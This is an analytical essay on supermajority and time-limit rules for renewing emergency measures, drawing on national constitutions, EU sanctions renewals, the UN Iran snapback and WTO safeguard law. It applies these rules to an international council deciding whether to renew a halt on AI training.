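Two national constitutions now require a larger majority for later renewals of an emergency. Under section 37 of South Africa's constitution (reproduced by Acts Online), a state of emergency lasts 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of all members, and every later one needs 60%. GroundUp's *Declaring a State of Emergency explained* adds that the Assembly must hold a public debate before each extension and can disapprove individual emergency regulations.

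Ackerman called this "a genuine breakthrough", because the people who wrote it had lived under the emergencies of the apartheid years. But he noticed that the second step, a 60% majority, was too low. The African National Congress (ANC) had won 266 of the Assembly's 400 seats in 1999, more than the 240 needed. It could have renewed an emergency indefinitely without other parties' votes until the 2019 election, when it fell to 230 seats.

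When the pandemic arrived less than a year later, the government declared a national state of disaster rather than a state of emergency. If it had declared an emergency in mid-March 2020, the initial 21 days and the first extension would have run out in early July, and each further extension would have needed at least ten votes from other parties. Under the Disaster Management Act of 2002, a state of disaster lasts three months, after which a minister can extend it by a month at a time without asking the Assembly. Ministers did so more than twenty times, and the state of disaster lasted until April 2022. In July 2020 a court rejected an opposition party's argument that a lockdown on this scale required a state of emergency.

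The government had reasons for this choice unrelated to the 60% rule. Section 37 requires a threat to the life of the nation and allows the state to suspend some rights, whereas disaster regulations can only limit them in ways a court finds justifiable. The same threshold came up in July 2021, when riots followed the jailing of former president Jacob Zuma. Daily Maverick (2021) called it "exceptionally high" and suggested that something like an armed insurrection or an attempted coup might meet it. The government sent in soldiers without declaring an emergency.

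Kenya requires larger majorities, and a simple majority is never enough to extend a declaration. Article 58 of its constitution, as published by the Kenya Law Reform Commission, limits a declaration to 14 days. The National Assembly can then extend it for up to two months at a time, after a public debate. The first extension needs two thirds of all members and any later one needs three quarters, which in an Assembly of 349 means 233 votes and then 262.

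Kenyan governments have also managed without declaring a state of emergency. During the pandemic they imposed a nightly curfew for nearly nineteen months under an ordinary public order law. After protesters broke into parliament on 25 June 2024, the government called out the army under a different article of the constitution from the one on emergencies. In an article from the following day, *Kenyan president has authority to declare a state of emergency under constitution*, Oki (2024) cites the Mau Mau uprising of the 1950s and the unrest after independence as examples of past emergencies, both from before the 2010 constitution.

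Neither country appears to have declared an emergency under its present clause, let alone renewed one past the first step. Governments still imposed curfews and deployed soldiers, so the clauses do not seem to have deterred them from using such measures. The record suggests that governments can easily leave a demanding emergency procedure unused when an easier law allows most of the same measures.

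### Older and flatter versions

Ackerman described South Africa's rule as the first of its kind in any constitution, but Sri Lanka had a cruder version two decades earlier. Its 1978 constitution required two thirds of all members of parliament to prolong an emergency beyond about ninety days. The governing party had won five sixths of the seats in 1977 and could meet that requirement alone. An emergency that began in 1983 continued for years, and in 1986 the same party amended the constitution to remove the rule. Constitutional amendments also needed two thirds, so any majority large enough to prolong an emergency could also abolish the rule.

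India in effect requires a larger majority to extend central rule over a state past the usual limit, though nobody designed the system that way. The central government can take over a state government if both houses of Parliament approve by simple majority every six months. Since 1978 the takeover cannot normally last beyond a year unless a national emergency is in force and the Election Commission certifies that the state cannot hold elections. Central rule in Punjab began in 1987, during an armed separatist campaign. To prolong it, Parliament amended the constitution four times between 1988 and 1991, each time with the required two thirds of voting members, and eventually allowed five years.

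If only a few legislators represent the people who bear a restriction, they cannot block its renewal even when the required majority is high. Punjab, for example, elected 13 of the 543 members of India's lower house. Ackerman recognized this problem when he doubted that rising majorities would do much for Arab Americans after 2001.

Other constitutions require the same large majority each time. Hungary's parliament must approve a prolonged "state of danger" by a two-thirds majority. Viktor Orbán's alliance won 135 of the 199 seats in 2022, two more than it needed, and repeatedly extended the emergency it declared that May over the war in Ukraine. Kenya's three-quarters requirement might be no stronger a check. In October 2024 the National Assembly impeached the deputy president with 281 votes, 19 more than a late renewal of an emergency would require, after much of the opposition had moved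 closer to the president.

### Replaying earlier renewals

The clauses have no record of use, so the next best test is the votes in countries that renew by simple majority. The table below compares Ackerman's thresholds with the votes on the French extensions after the attacks of November 2015. The renewal periods do not match exactly, because the French extensions lasted from two to nearly seven months.

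| Vote in the National Assembly | Majority the escalator would require | Share of votes cast | Share of all 577 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | 60% | 87% | 37% |
| May 2016 | 70% | just under 70% | 8% |
| July 2016 | 80% | 95% | 85% |
| December 2016 | 80% | 90% | 50% |
| July 2017 | 80% | 91% | 24% |

If only votes cast counted, the emergency would have narrowly failed in May 2016. After the attack in Nice seven weeks later, a new emergency would still have needed 70% under the fall-back rule, and it would have received far more. If all members counted, as they do in South Africa and Kenya, four of the five extensions would have failed on the actual attendance. But members who skip a vote that is already won would attend if their votes were needed. The main parties of left and right both supported the emergency, so it would probably have survived.

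Spain was more divided. On Ackerman's schedule, the first state of alarm of 2020 would have needed 60% from the end of May or the end of June, depending on whether the simple-majority period lasted two months or three. By May the government had 177 votes in a house of 350. The alarm ended on 21 June, so an escalator would have shortened it by three weeks at most. That October the house approved a second alarm for six months. It would have reached the 60% stage around the turn of the year, as the winter wave was rising. The 194 votes for it were 16 short of 60% of the members, but 79% of the votes cast, because the main opposition party abstained.

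An escalator would thus have had little effect on a restriction that both sides of politics wanted, but a large effect on one that divided them. It would probably have ended the American surveillance powers, whose last extension before the Snowden leak got 62% of the votes cast in the House. That fits Ackerman's concern with partisan abuse, but it does not protect against a mistake both sides make. Whether the majority is counted from all members or only from votes cast can matter as much as the percentage, since it determines whether an abstention helps or hurts the government.

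### Who would adopt it

In *Self-Defeating Proposals*, a response to the book that grew out of the 2004 essay, the legal scholar Vermeule (2006) argued that the politicians Ackerman describes could not be expected to enact the escalator. If legislators panic after an attack and governments exploit the panic, the same people will not pass a law that ties their hands. Posner and Vermeule later generalised the charge in *Inside or Outside the System?*, with the escalator among their examples. They argued that scholars explain officials' behaviour by self-interest and then offer those officials proposals that only public-spirited people would adopt. Economists had already met this problem when they began to treat governments as self-interested and found that such governments had no reason to follow good advice. Barzun, replying in the same law review, questioned whether the inconsistency is real.

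The best answer is that a legislature could bind its frightened future self during a calm period, since people who panic in the weeks after an attack may think quite clearly five years later. Ackerman wanted the law in place before the next attack, but he expected opposition. In *This Is Not a War*, a 2004 reply to other critics, he expected civil libertarians to oppose any such statute and President Bush to fight it unless the Supreme Court first rejected Bush's claims to detain people on his own authority. Literary Hub's *The President Has Too Much Power to Make War*, from early in Donald Trump's first term, called Trump's conduct perhaps the last realistic political opportunity for a new emergency statute. Congress has not passed one. The most prominent bill since then, the ARTICLE ONE Act of 2019, would have ended emergencies after 30 days unless Congress approved them by simple majority.

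South Africa and Kenya did adopt escalators, so politicians will sometimes accept them. But the ANC held 63% of the Assembly's seats when the drafters settled on 60%, so it gave up little by agreeing. Sri Lanka's governing party removed a similar requirement when it became inconvenient. Self-interested politicians seem most likely to agree to an escalator when none of them knows who will be in government when it applies.

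In the United States, the escalator would also be hard to keep in force. Ackerman proposed a statute because the constitution is so hard to amend, but one Congress cannot bind the next, so a simple majority could repeal the escalator or write an exception to it. Congress may be able to get around it even without repeal. In 2025 the House stopped counting days toward the deadline for a vote on the tariff emergency in order to avoid holding one.

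In an article on emergency lawmaking, Vermeule also disputed that panic makes legislatures give away too much. He argued that fear, urgency and solidarity help civil libertarians as well as the executive, so emergencies do not make legislatures grant more than a rational legislature would. A British example partly supports him. Four months after the London bombings of July 2005, the government asked for power to hold terrorism suspects for 90 days without charge. The House of Commons refused by 322 votes to 291 and settled on 28 days. But that was still double the existing limit, and one vote does not show that legislatures usually grant the right amount of power.

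### Whether to have a separate regime at all

Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, doubted that a country needs special rules for emergencies. They found it unclear which special powers Ackerman was proposing. He usually writes as if the main power were detention, but at other points he seems to allow almost any counter-terrorism measure, and he does not make clear whether Congress or the president would choose the measures. Tribe and Gudridge also objected to setting aside ordinary constitutional law, which they see as a connected body of argument about the limits of government, built up through past conflicts.

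Tribe and Gudridge's objection about memory bears most directly on time limits. Ackerman wants an emergency to leave no precedent behind. Tribe and Gudridge replied that such forgetting would be superficial, and that constitutional law needs to remember how a country once justified a wrong. They had in mind *Korematsu*, the 1944 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld the expulsion of Japanese Americans from their homes. On this view, even an emergency that ends on schedule may teach officials what they can get away with.

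Ackerman conceded that his critics had found many real problems, but he thought they preferred "the devils they know". Judges might protect individual detainees, he argued, but they would not stop a president from declaring a "war on terrorism" that had no enemy able to surrender and so no end. Throughout the Vietnam War, the Supreme Court had refused to hear any case on whether the war was constitutional. Under his proposal, a president could declare an emergency instead of a war, and the rising majorities needed to renew it would ensure that it ended. Tribe and Gudridge had already denied that they were simply choosing courts over Congress, and they accepted that Congress has a crucial role in limiting the executive.

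*The Priority of Morality* (Cole, 2004), a third essay in the exchange, starts from the mass preventive detention that Attorney General John Ashcroft announced after September 11 and objects on moral grounds. Most of these criticisms concern what the executive may do during an emergency. A reader could accept all of them and still want rising majorities for a narrow, well-defined power, such as closing an airspace or suspending a licence. But they show a limit of the escalator, which controls how long a measure lasts and only indirectly affects how harsh it is in the first weeks.

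### A danger that does not fade

The escalator makes a restriction harder to continue whether the emergency was a false alarm or the danger is as great as ever. If 75% of legislators support renewal in both cases, the restriction ends after six or seven months in both. Restrictions end sooner for false alarms than for real emergencies only if support falls faster when the danger has passed, and support also falls for other reasons, such as fatigue, cost and an approaching election.

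Ackerman answers that if the danger continues, further attacks will restore the votes for renewal, as the French vote after the Nice attack showed. This works for dangers that become visible by doing harm, but it works badly when the restriction has prevented the harm, because a successful restriction then looks the same as an unnecessary one. A halt of AI training could raise this difficulty, since a dangerous model causes no incidents if nobody has trained it.

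He also wrote that the design makes most sense for societies with occasional attacks, and he did not suppose it could restrain a government facing something like a Palestinian uprising that continued at full intensity for years. He thought it a mistake for constitutions to treat war, natural disaster and terrorism alike, and pointed to Canada's Emergencies Act, which has separate rules for four kinds of emergency. Rules that suit a threat to the state's existence would be too permissive for terrorism, and by the same reasoning an escalator built for terrorism may be too strict for a threat that grows. A drafter who expects a lasting danger could stop raising the required majority after the second or third step, or move the measure into ordinary legislation, where a simple majority can decide on a full record.

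### What emergency clauses change

The book chapter *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* reports that about 90% of the world's constitutions contain emergency provisions, and that governments use them often and seldom harmlessly. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared such provisions across countries and found that the easier it is to declare an emergency, the more basic rights suffer after a disaster. They also found that equally severe natural disasters kill more people where the constitution gives the executive greater advantages in an emergency. They had not expected the higher death tolls, and thought the most likely explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

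These are correlations, and countries that write permissive clauses may differ in other ways that matter more. They do suggest that procedure has some effect, at least on the decision to declare an emergency. They are not evidence about rising majorities, because too few constitutions have them and the two with the clearest versions have not used them. As South Africa's disaster law shows, comparing emergency clauses also misses whatever a government does without declaring an emergency, so a country with a strict clause and a loose disaster law can look well restrained. Anyone drafting a rising-majority rule would need to look at the other powers the same official holds, and either apply the rule to those as well or expect the official to use them first.

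## How renewal thresholds create blocking minorities in international councils

Ackerman designed his escalator for parliaments. An order that halts AI training in several countries would more likely have to win its renewals in a council of states, which has far fewer members. At the 80% step, eight governments could defeat a renewal in a council of 35, whereas it would take 88 members to do so in the US House.

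### Counting the blockers

In a council of *N* members where a motion needs *k* yes votes, the blocking minority is

*N* − *k* + 1

because once that many members refuse, at most *k* − 1 remain to vote yes. The table applies the formula to the invented 35-member council that has to renew the director's halt. Its last three columns give the chance that a renewal passes under different assumptions about how members vote. In the "independent" column, each of the 35 decides separately and votes yes with probability 0.75. In the "bloc" column, eight members always vote the same way as each other, still with a 75% chance of yes. In the "opposed" column, those eight always refuse. The other 27 members decide separately, as before, in both of these cases.

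| Share of all members required | Yes votes needed | Members who can block | Independent | Bloc of eight | Eight opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 18 | 18 | 99.9% | 97% | 89% |
| 60% | 21 | 15 | 98% | 87% | 47% |
| 70% | 25 | 11 | 76% | 72% | 2% |
| 80% | 28 | 8 | 32% | 48% | 0% |

When members vote independently, a typical vote produces about 26 yes votes, which is enough to pass at 60% (21 votes) and 70% (25 votes) but not at 80% (28 votes). On Ackerman's schedule, a halt must pass four votes to get through its first 80% renewal. The chance of passing all four is about 24% if members decide afresh each time. It rises to 32% if they never change their minds, because any 28 members who carry the last vote would also have carried the earlier ones.

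Governments don't vote independently. They belong to alliances, depend on each other for trade and defence, and exchange support on one question for support on another. When some of them vote as a bloc, very high and very low vote counts become more likely. At a 60% threshold this lowers the chance of renewal, because one bloc's refusal can defeat a renewal that would otherwise have been very likely to pass. At 80% it raises the chance, because a bloc that favours the halt delivers eight votes at once. A bloc firmly against the halt reduces the chance much more, to about even at 60% and close to zero at 70%, even though three quarters of the remaining members, on average, want the halt to continue.

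In the table, an abstention or an absence counts as a refusal because the threshold is a share of all members. Many councils count only the votes cast. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, also has 35 members, and it decides most questions by a majority of those present and voting. In June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions and two members not voting. Those 19 votes were 86% of the votes cast but 54% of the members. They would have met an 80% threshold based on votes cast, but not a 60% threshold based on all members.

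A minority of the UN Security Council can block a substantive decision in two ways. The decision needs nine votes from the 15 members, so any seven can defeat it by abstaining. Any one of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can also defeat it, but only by voting no. The Soviet Union was boycotting the Council in June 1950, so it could not veto that month's resolutions on the Korean War.

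Weighted voting can let a single member block a decision. The International Monetary Fund, which has more than 190 members, gives larger economies more votes and requires 85% of the votes for its most important decisions. The United States has about 16.5%, so it can block these decisions alone. If a council on AI weighted votes by computing power, the states that host the largest developers could probably block any renewal by themselves.

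### States in place of legislators

Ackerman's case for rising majorities assumes that those who vote no judge the danger more honestly than the government does. In a council, a state may vote no because the halted company is one of its own. The company pays taxes there, employs its citizens and may supply its army, so the government has reasons to end the halt whether or not the model is dangerous. Most companies that train the most advanced models are in the United States or China. To end a halt at the 80% step, those two governments would need six allies, and each could probably find six without the other. At the 60% step they would need 13.

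Other members may be biased towards renewal. A government whose companies lag behind gains time to catch up when a rival's company has to stop, so it might vote to renew a halt after the danger has passed. Requiring a large majority protects the host state against this, so a host's refusal to renew is not always a failure of the system.

In a council with one vote per state, the states burdened by a restriction can block it much more easily than Punjab's few members could in the Indian parliament. There is also a practical argument for letting them, since a company will normally stop only if its own government makes it. If a council renewed a halt over the objections of the state where the company is based, that state might ignore the decision, as Russia ignored a valid order from the International Court of Justice in 2022.

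### Unanimity every six months

Since 2014 the European Union (EU) has imposed two sets of sanctions on Russia. One restricts whole sectors, such as energy and finance, and the other freezes the assets of listed people and companies and bans the people from travelling. Until 2026 all 27 members had to agree to renew both sets every six months, so a single member could block renewal.

No renewal has ever failed, but the threat of failure gave Hungary leverage. Newsbomb's *Σλοβακία* (2026), relaying Politico, reports that the six-month term for the listings was itself a compromise with Hungary, whose prime minister at the time, Viktor Orbán, then used each expiry date to win further concessions. The renewal of March 2026 followed the pattern. Ambassadors failed to agree during a full Friday of talks because Hungary and Slovakia would not give up their vetoes, and governments completed the renewal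 in writing the next day. They dropped two living people and five dead ones from a list of about 2,600. Shorouk News' *الاتحاد الأوروبي يمدد عقوبات على أشخاص وكيانات مرتبطة بروسيا* reports that Slovakia had also wanted the billionaires Alisher Usmanov and Mikhail Fridman removed, but both stayed on.

After Orbán left office, the other governments tried to renew the sanctions for longer periods. In June 2026 they renewed the sectoral sanctions for a year for the first time. *European Union fails to extend sanctions against Russia for one year* (2026) reports that when they proposed the same for the listings, Slovakia refused on 2 and 9 September, insisting on six months and the removal of several names. By 14 September, a day before the listings expired, France, one of Ukraine's firmest supporters, had joined Slovakia in asking for Usmanov's removal, and the ambassadors could agree only on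 a seven-day extension. A French diplomat attributed the request to a "specific national security issue", according to The Straits Times' *EU envoys extend Russia sanctions by seven days to debate six-month renewal* (2026).

Latvia then objected to removing Usmanov and Fridman from the list. On 22 September the governments agreed to remove both men, along with a former university rector and a company linked to a Russian oil-smuggling vessel, and to renew the other listings for three years, to September 2029. A spokesperson for Ireland, which was chairing the talks, called this a "difficult compromise", according to The Insider's *EU extends Russia sanctions for three years, lifts restrictions on billionaires* (2026). Latvia and Belgium abstained, according to The Brussels Times' *EU members extend Russia sanctions but delist two oligarchs* (2026). Under EU rules an abstention does not defeat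 a decision that requires unanimity, so Latvia could let the deal through without voting for it. Latvia also decided to impose its own national sanctions on the two men.

When a measure expires by default and everyone must agree to renew it, the government that cares least about it has the most bargaining power. Latvia and Slovakia could both veto the renewal of the EU's personal sanctions against Russia, but Slovakia could get more in return for its consent. If the talks failed, nearly 3,000 listings would lapse together, and Latvia minded that far more than Slovakia did. Babel's *EU to extend personal sanctions against Russia for three years* (2026) quotes the Latvian prime minister, Andris Kulbergs, who said that the choice lay "between a bad and a much worse" decision.

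The three-year term avoided repeated renewal votes, but it also removed five reviews that six-month terms would have required before September 2029. Slovakia had refused a one-year term two weeks before it accepted three years, which suggests that it saw the length of the term mostly as something to bargain with. People who remain listed can still go to the EU's courts, but member governments no longer have to review the list every six months.

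### Moving the frozen assets

In 2022 the EU immobilised some $247 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves under the sectoral sanctions, so that freeze also depended on a unanimous vote every six months. In 2025 governments were discussing a loan to Ukraine backed by the money. As the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains, they feared that one member could veto a renewal and force the Union to return the assets to Russia.

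On 12 December 2025, the EU moved its freeze on Russian assets to a new legal basis, Article 122(1) of one of its founding treaties, which allows emergency measures when the Union's economy is in serious difficulty. Such measures need only a qualified majority, which is at least 15 of the 27 states with at least 65% of the population. Blocking one takes either 13 states or at least four states with more than 35% of the population. Ambassadors backed the text by a "very clear majority", according to NV's *EU tightens grip on frozen Russian assets, bypassing Hungary* (2025).

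*Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) bans any transfer of the Russian central bank's frozen assets to the bank or for its benefit. It describes the ban as temporary but sets no end date. The ban ends when Russia has stopped the war, has paid Ukraine enough reparations to rebuild without economic harm to the Union, and has objectively ceased to be a serious risk to the Union's economy. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must review the ban by 31 December 2026 and every 12 months after that, but no vote has to follow. A government that wants to release the money must now wait for the Commission to propose it and then find a qualified majority. Before the regulation, it needed only to refuse once to renew the freeze.

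*Article 122 TFEU* (Kreilinger, 2025), an analysis for the Swedish research institute SIEPS, calls this a "legal workaround" that froze the assets temporarily, though the freeze could last indefinitely. The Union had previously used Article 122 for loan schemes, for instance in the euro crisis and the pandemic. *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) goes further, arguing that the freeze is still foreign policy, for which the treaties require unanimity, and that the Council therefore exceeded its powers. If a court agreed, its ruling could also undermine a €90 billion loan to Ukraine secured by the assets.

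In the regulation's preamble, the Council answers that money returned to Russia would pay for more war and more sabotage inside the Union, and that the war had already reduced the typical member's annual growth by 1.9 percentage points in 2022 and 2023, compared with forecasts. Even if the figures are right, almost any dispute with a hostile neighbour would count as an economic emergency under this argument. Poland's government made a similar move when its border emergency reached the constitutional time limit. In both cases, a majority that could not extend a measure under one rule used another rule that it could satisfy.

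### The reverse veto

In the Security Council a single permanent member can also keep a measure in force. If the Council imposes sanctions without an end date, ending them takes a new resolution, which any permanent member can veto. The legal scholar David Caron called this the "reverse veto" in 1993. He had in mind the sanctions that the Council imposed on Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Several members later wanted to lift or loosen them, but the United States and Britain did not, and the general trade embargo lasted until May 2003, after those two countries had overthrown the Iraqi government. Caron suggested that the Council could avoid the problem by setting a different voting rule for ending a measure in the resolution that imposes it.

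In 2000 the UN Security Council began to put end dates on some sanctions, which lets a permanent member end them by vetoing their renewal. In August 2023 thirteen of the fifteen members voted to renew sanctions on Mali, but Russia vetoed the resolution and the sanctions ended. The sanctions on North Korea have no end date, but the mandate of the experts who monitored them did. Russia vetoed its renewal in March 2024, which ended 14 years of monitoring but left the sanctions in place.

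### The Iran snapback

In 2015 Iran agreed with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the EU to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Security Council endorsed the deal unanimously in resolution 2231 (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015). Western governments would not give up the existing UN sanctions if Russia or China could later veto their return. The negotiators therefore agreed that the Council would vote on whether to *continue the relief*, so that a veto would bring the sanctions back.

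Security Council Report (2025), a research organisation that follows the Council, describes the steps of this "snapback". A party that believes another is in "significant non-performance" first takes the matter to the deal's own dispute process, which has up to 35 days to resolve it. If that fails, the party may notify the Security Council, which starts a 30-day period. If no member submits a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief within ten days, the Council's president must submit one and put it to a vote. Unless the Council adopts such a resolution within the 30 days, the old sanctions return. Any one of the three Western permanent members could therefore use its veto to restore them.

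This power would expire with Resolution 2231, which was due to terminate on 18 October 2025, so states had to send notification by about 18 September for the process to finish in time. Britain, France and Germany sent theirs on 28 August. They offered to postpone the deadline if Iran let inspectors back, dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to negotiations.

On 19 September the Council voted on a draft under which the old sanctions resolutions would "remain terminated". Four members voted in favour, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The Western vetoes made no difference, because the draft was five votes short of the nine it needed. A week later Russia and China proposed a delay until 18 April 2026, and nine members voted against that too. The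 sanctions returned on 27 September, 30 days after the notification.

Iran had replied on the first day that the three governments had bypassed the deal's dispute process. They had opened that process in January 2020 without reaching a settlement, so the argument was about whether such an old complaint counted. Russia argued that the three had broken the deal themselves and so lost the right to invoke it. The British representative answered that the resolution requires only a notification from a party that believes there has been significant non-performance.

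She had the better argument on the text. One government's belief is enough to trigger the snapback, and nobody has to test it. The only real restriction is on who may send the notification. In August 2020 the United States tried to start the snapback two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal, and 13 of the other 14 Security Council members, including Britain, France and Germany, rejected its claim that it was still a participant. Five years later those three governments had their own standing challenged, although they had never withdrawn from the deal.

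No court has ruled on the dispute, and the Council has been split ever since. Russia and China maintain that the snapback never happened and that the Council's business with Iran ended when resolution 2231 expired on schedule. In March 2026 they objected to the Council meeting on the subject. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* reports that they lost the vote by 11 to two. They could not block the meeting because the veto does not apply to procedural questions.

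Russia and China have had more success against the bodies that monitor the sanctions. The sanctions committee cannot work because the Council's members have not agreed on a chair. In April the UN's staff proposed eight experts for a monitoring panel, but Russia and China rejected them, according to diplomats cited in *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (The National, 2026). On 9 September the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council, and the next day *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026) reported that the two countries opposed reviving the committee. On 17 September they vetoed a one-year extension of the mandate of the panel, which had never sat, although 11 members supported the extension.

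The British ambassador insisted after the veto that the sanctions "remain fully in force". She may well be formally right, but the snapback protected only the sanctions from a veto. Everything that needed a new decision, including the chair and the experts, could still be blocked. The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) mentions a possible substitute, a monitoring team of like-minded states outside the Council, like the one that followed the end of the North Korea panel. States that deny the sanctions exist are unlikely to cooperate with such a team. A council that wanted to keep a halt of AI training in force would have to protect both the halt and its inspectors from vetoes.

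### Four remedies

The simplest way to weaken a blocking minority is to lower the threshold, or to stop raising it. If the invented council never went above 60%, eight determined opponents would defeat a renewal about half the time instead of every time. But 21 states could then keep a needless halt going, some of them because it suits their own companies. A council should also make this choice in advance. When the EU changed the rule for the frozen assets midway, it gave opponents a serious legal argument.

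Another remedy is to exclude members with an interest in the outcome. Under the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Security Council votes on settling it peacefully, but the rule does not cover votes on sanctions or force, and members have mostly ignored it. Peters notes in *The war in Ukraine and the curtailment of the veto* that Russia repeatedly vetoed draft resolutions about its own military activities in Ukraine, in 2014 and in 2022. The EU has a firmer rule, under which a state accused of breaching the Union's basic values has no vote on its own case.

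A blocking minority can still form when interested states are excluded from the vote. Suppose the two main host states lose their votes. Of the 33 members left, 27 must vote yes at the 80% step, so seven can block. The hosts' six allies would need one more state. It is also hard to decide which states count as interested. If the halt covers one company's training run, the host state is easy to identify, but a state that hosts a rival company gains from the same halt. If it covers a whole class of runs, states that make the chips, run the data centres or buy the models have interests too. An excluded host also still has to enforce the result.

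A double majority requires a motion to win two counts, as the EU's qualified majority does with states and population. For AI, the obvious version would be a majority of host states and a majority of the others. Using this rule for renewal would strengthen the hosts. If the council had eight hosts, four of them could block renewal, whereas blocking it at the 80% step takes eight opponents.

In the International Seabed Authority, which governs mining on the deep ocean floor, as few as three states can block an important decision. Its 36-member council needs a two-thirds majority for such decisions, and a majority within any one of several interest groups, some with only four members, can still defeat them. A double majority like this protects a halt of AI training only if it applies to ending the halt, because then the states that host the training could not end it without winning over some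 of the others.

The last remedy is to have a technical panel decide whether the danger continues and let its finding stand unless the council overturns it. The Security Council used such a rule for sales of nuclear-related goods to Iran under the 2015 deal. A commission of the deal's parties reviewed each proposed sale, and its recommendation counted as approved after five working days unless the Council adopted a resolution to reject it (UN Security Council, 2016). Similarly, the seabed council needs a two-thirds majority, with a majority in every interest group, to reject a mining plan that its technical commission recommends. If it does not act within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan goes ahead.

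Suppose the invented council needed a 60% vote to overturn a panel finding. The eight opponents would then need 13 more votes to end a halt that the panel supported, and 15 members could keep it in force. The same rule would help the company if the panel found that the danger had passed, since the halt's supporters would need 21 votes to prolong it, so neither the hosts nor their rivals could decide the outcome with only a few allies.

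This gives a lot of power to experts, who may be slow to declare a danger over, as WHO's polio committee has been for more than twelve years. A panel can judge whether a model is likely to cause harm, but whether preventing that harm justifies the halt is a political question that the council would need to decide itself. States can also block a panel before it makes any findings, as Russia and China did when they kept the Iran panel from ever sitting by refusing its members. The rule that protects the findings would therefore have to cover appointments as well, so that nominees take office unless the council rejects them and stay until it has chosen their successors.

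## Trade safeguards: capped extensions and restrictions that must loosen

In an international council, a few members can end a restriction by refusing to renew it. World trade law avoids this problem by requiring no vote. A member government of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may impose a safeguard against a surge of imports, and later extend it, on its own authority. Fixed time limits and obligations that grow over time constrain the government instead. The longer the safeguard lasts, the more it can cost the government that imposed it, and it must end after eight years.

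### Why trade law has an escape

WTO members promise each other to keep tariffs below agreed levels, but they may break the promise when imports rise. *Safeguards* (Bown and Crowley 2005) traces this rule to a 1942 trade agreement between the United States and Mexico. The US government feared that a lower tariff might bring in far more goods than it expected, so it insisted on a right to raise the tariff again. The drafters of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that the WTO now administers, put a similar right into Article XIX. A government that can reverse a tariff cut has less to fear from agreeing to it. Bown and Crowley also explain safeguards less flatteringly, as a way for governments to favour industries with political influence.

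A safeguard restricts fair competition, whereas an anti-dumping duty applies to imports whose prices the importing government considers unfair. The GATT therefore required governments that used safeguards to offer the affected exporters something in return, usually lower tariffs on other products, or face retaliation. As tariffs fell, governments had less left to offer, and in the 1980s many turned to "voluntary" export restraints, under which an importing country asked an exporting country to limit its own sales. The exporters often agreed because they received the higher prices that resulted. One such arrangement, on Japanese cars sold in the United States, raised their price by 14% in both 1983 and 1984. The GATT neither allowed nor clearly banned these deals, and they had no required end date.

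Governments tried in the 1970s to agree on a maximum duration for safeguards. The talks failed in 1979, mainly over whether a safeguard could single out one country's exports, according to Japan's trade ministry, METI. The Agreement on Safeguards, in force since 1995, set the time limits and banned voluntary export restraints. It also made safeguards less burdensome to use in their first three years, partly to draw governments back from the alternatives.

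### What the Agreement requires as time passes

Under the WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards*, a government must normally investigate before it restricts imports. It must hear importers and exporters, publish its reasons, and show that rising imports have caused or threaten serious injury to a domestic industry. A threat counts only if it is "clearly imminent" and rests on facts rather than conjecture.

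In critical circumstances, Article 6 allows a government to impose a provisional safeguard for up to 200 days while its investigation continues, if it makes a preliminary finding of "clear evidence". The measure should be a tariff, and the government must promptly refund the money if the investigation finds no injury. The refund does not make up for lost sales, but it moves part of the cost of a false alarm from importers to the government. The 200 days count towards every later limit, so a government gains no extra time by starting early.

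A full safeguard can last up to four years. To extend it, the authorities must investigate again and find that it is still necessary and that the industry is adjusting, for instance by modernising its plants. This prevents a government from extending protection on old evidence or for an industry that is not adapting. The total, including any provisional period, cannot exceed eight years, or ten if a developing country imposes the safeguard.

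Any safeguard expected to last more than a year must loosen at regular intervals, and an extension may not be stricter than the safeguard was at the end of its first term. If a safeguard stayed at full strength until its last day, the protected industry would have more to lose from its expiry and more reason to fight it. If a safeguard lasts more than three years, the government must also review it by its midpoint and consider ending it or loosening it faster, which gives the government a reason to check early whether the injury has passed.

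The government must also try to compensate the exporting countries. If they reach no agreement within 30 days, those countries may suspend trade concessions of equivalent value, in practice by raising their own tariffs. But they must wait three years if the safeguard follows the rules and responds to an absolute increase in imports. Bown and Crowley say that governments rarely offer compensation because of this exception, and that it may tempt some to impose safeguards they would otherwise have avoided. Retaliation becomes possible in the fourth year, when the government is likely to be considering an extension.

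After a safeguard ends, the government may not impose another on the same product for as long as the first one lasted, with a minimum of two years. This rules out an immediate redeclaration like Governor Whitmer's in Michigan. The government can reimpose a safeguard of 180 days or less sooner, once a year has passed since it began, but only a limited number of times in five years.

The WTO's Committee on Safeguards monitors these measures but cannot end them. In April 2026 it reviewed actions on 38 products, 12 of them steel or other metals, according to Freight News' *WTO members review safeguard actions, exchange views on measures affecting steel products* (2026). An exporting country that objects has to bring a dispute or, when the rules allow, retaliate.

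### American steel and solar panels

President George W. Bush announced a safeguard on steel on 5 March 2002. It imposed tariffs of up to 30% from 20 March, for three years and a day, with the top rate falling to 24% in the second year and 18% in the third. The EU and seven other members challenged the safeguard at the WTO. The EU also prepared tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, which would begin five days after the WTO adopted a final ruling against it.

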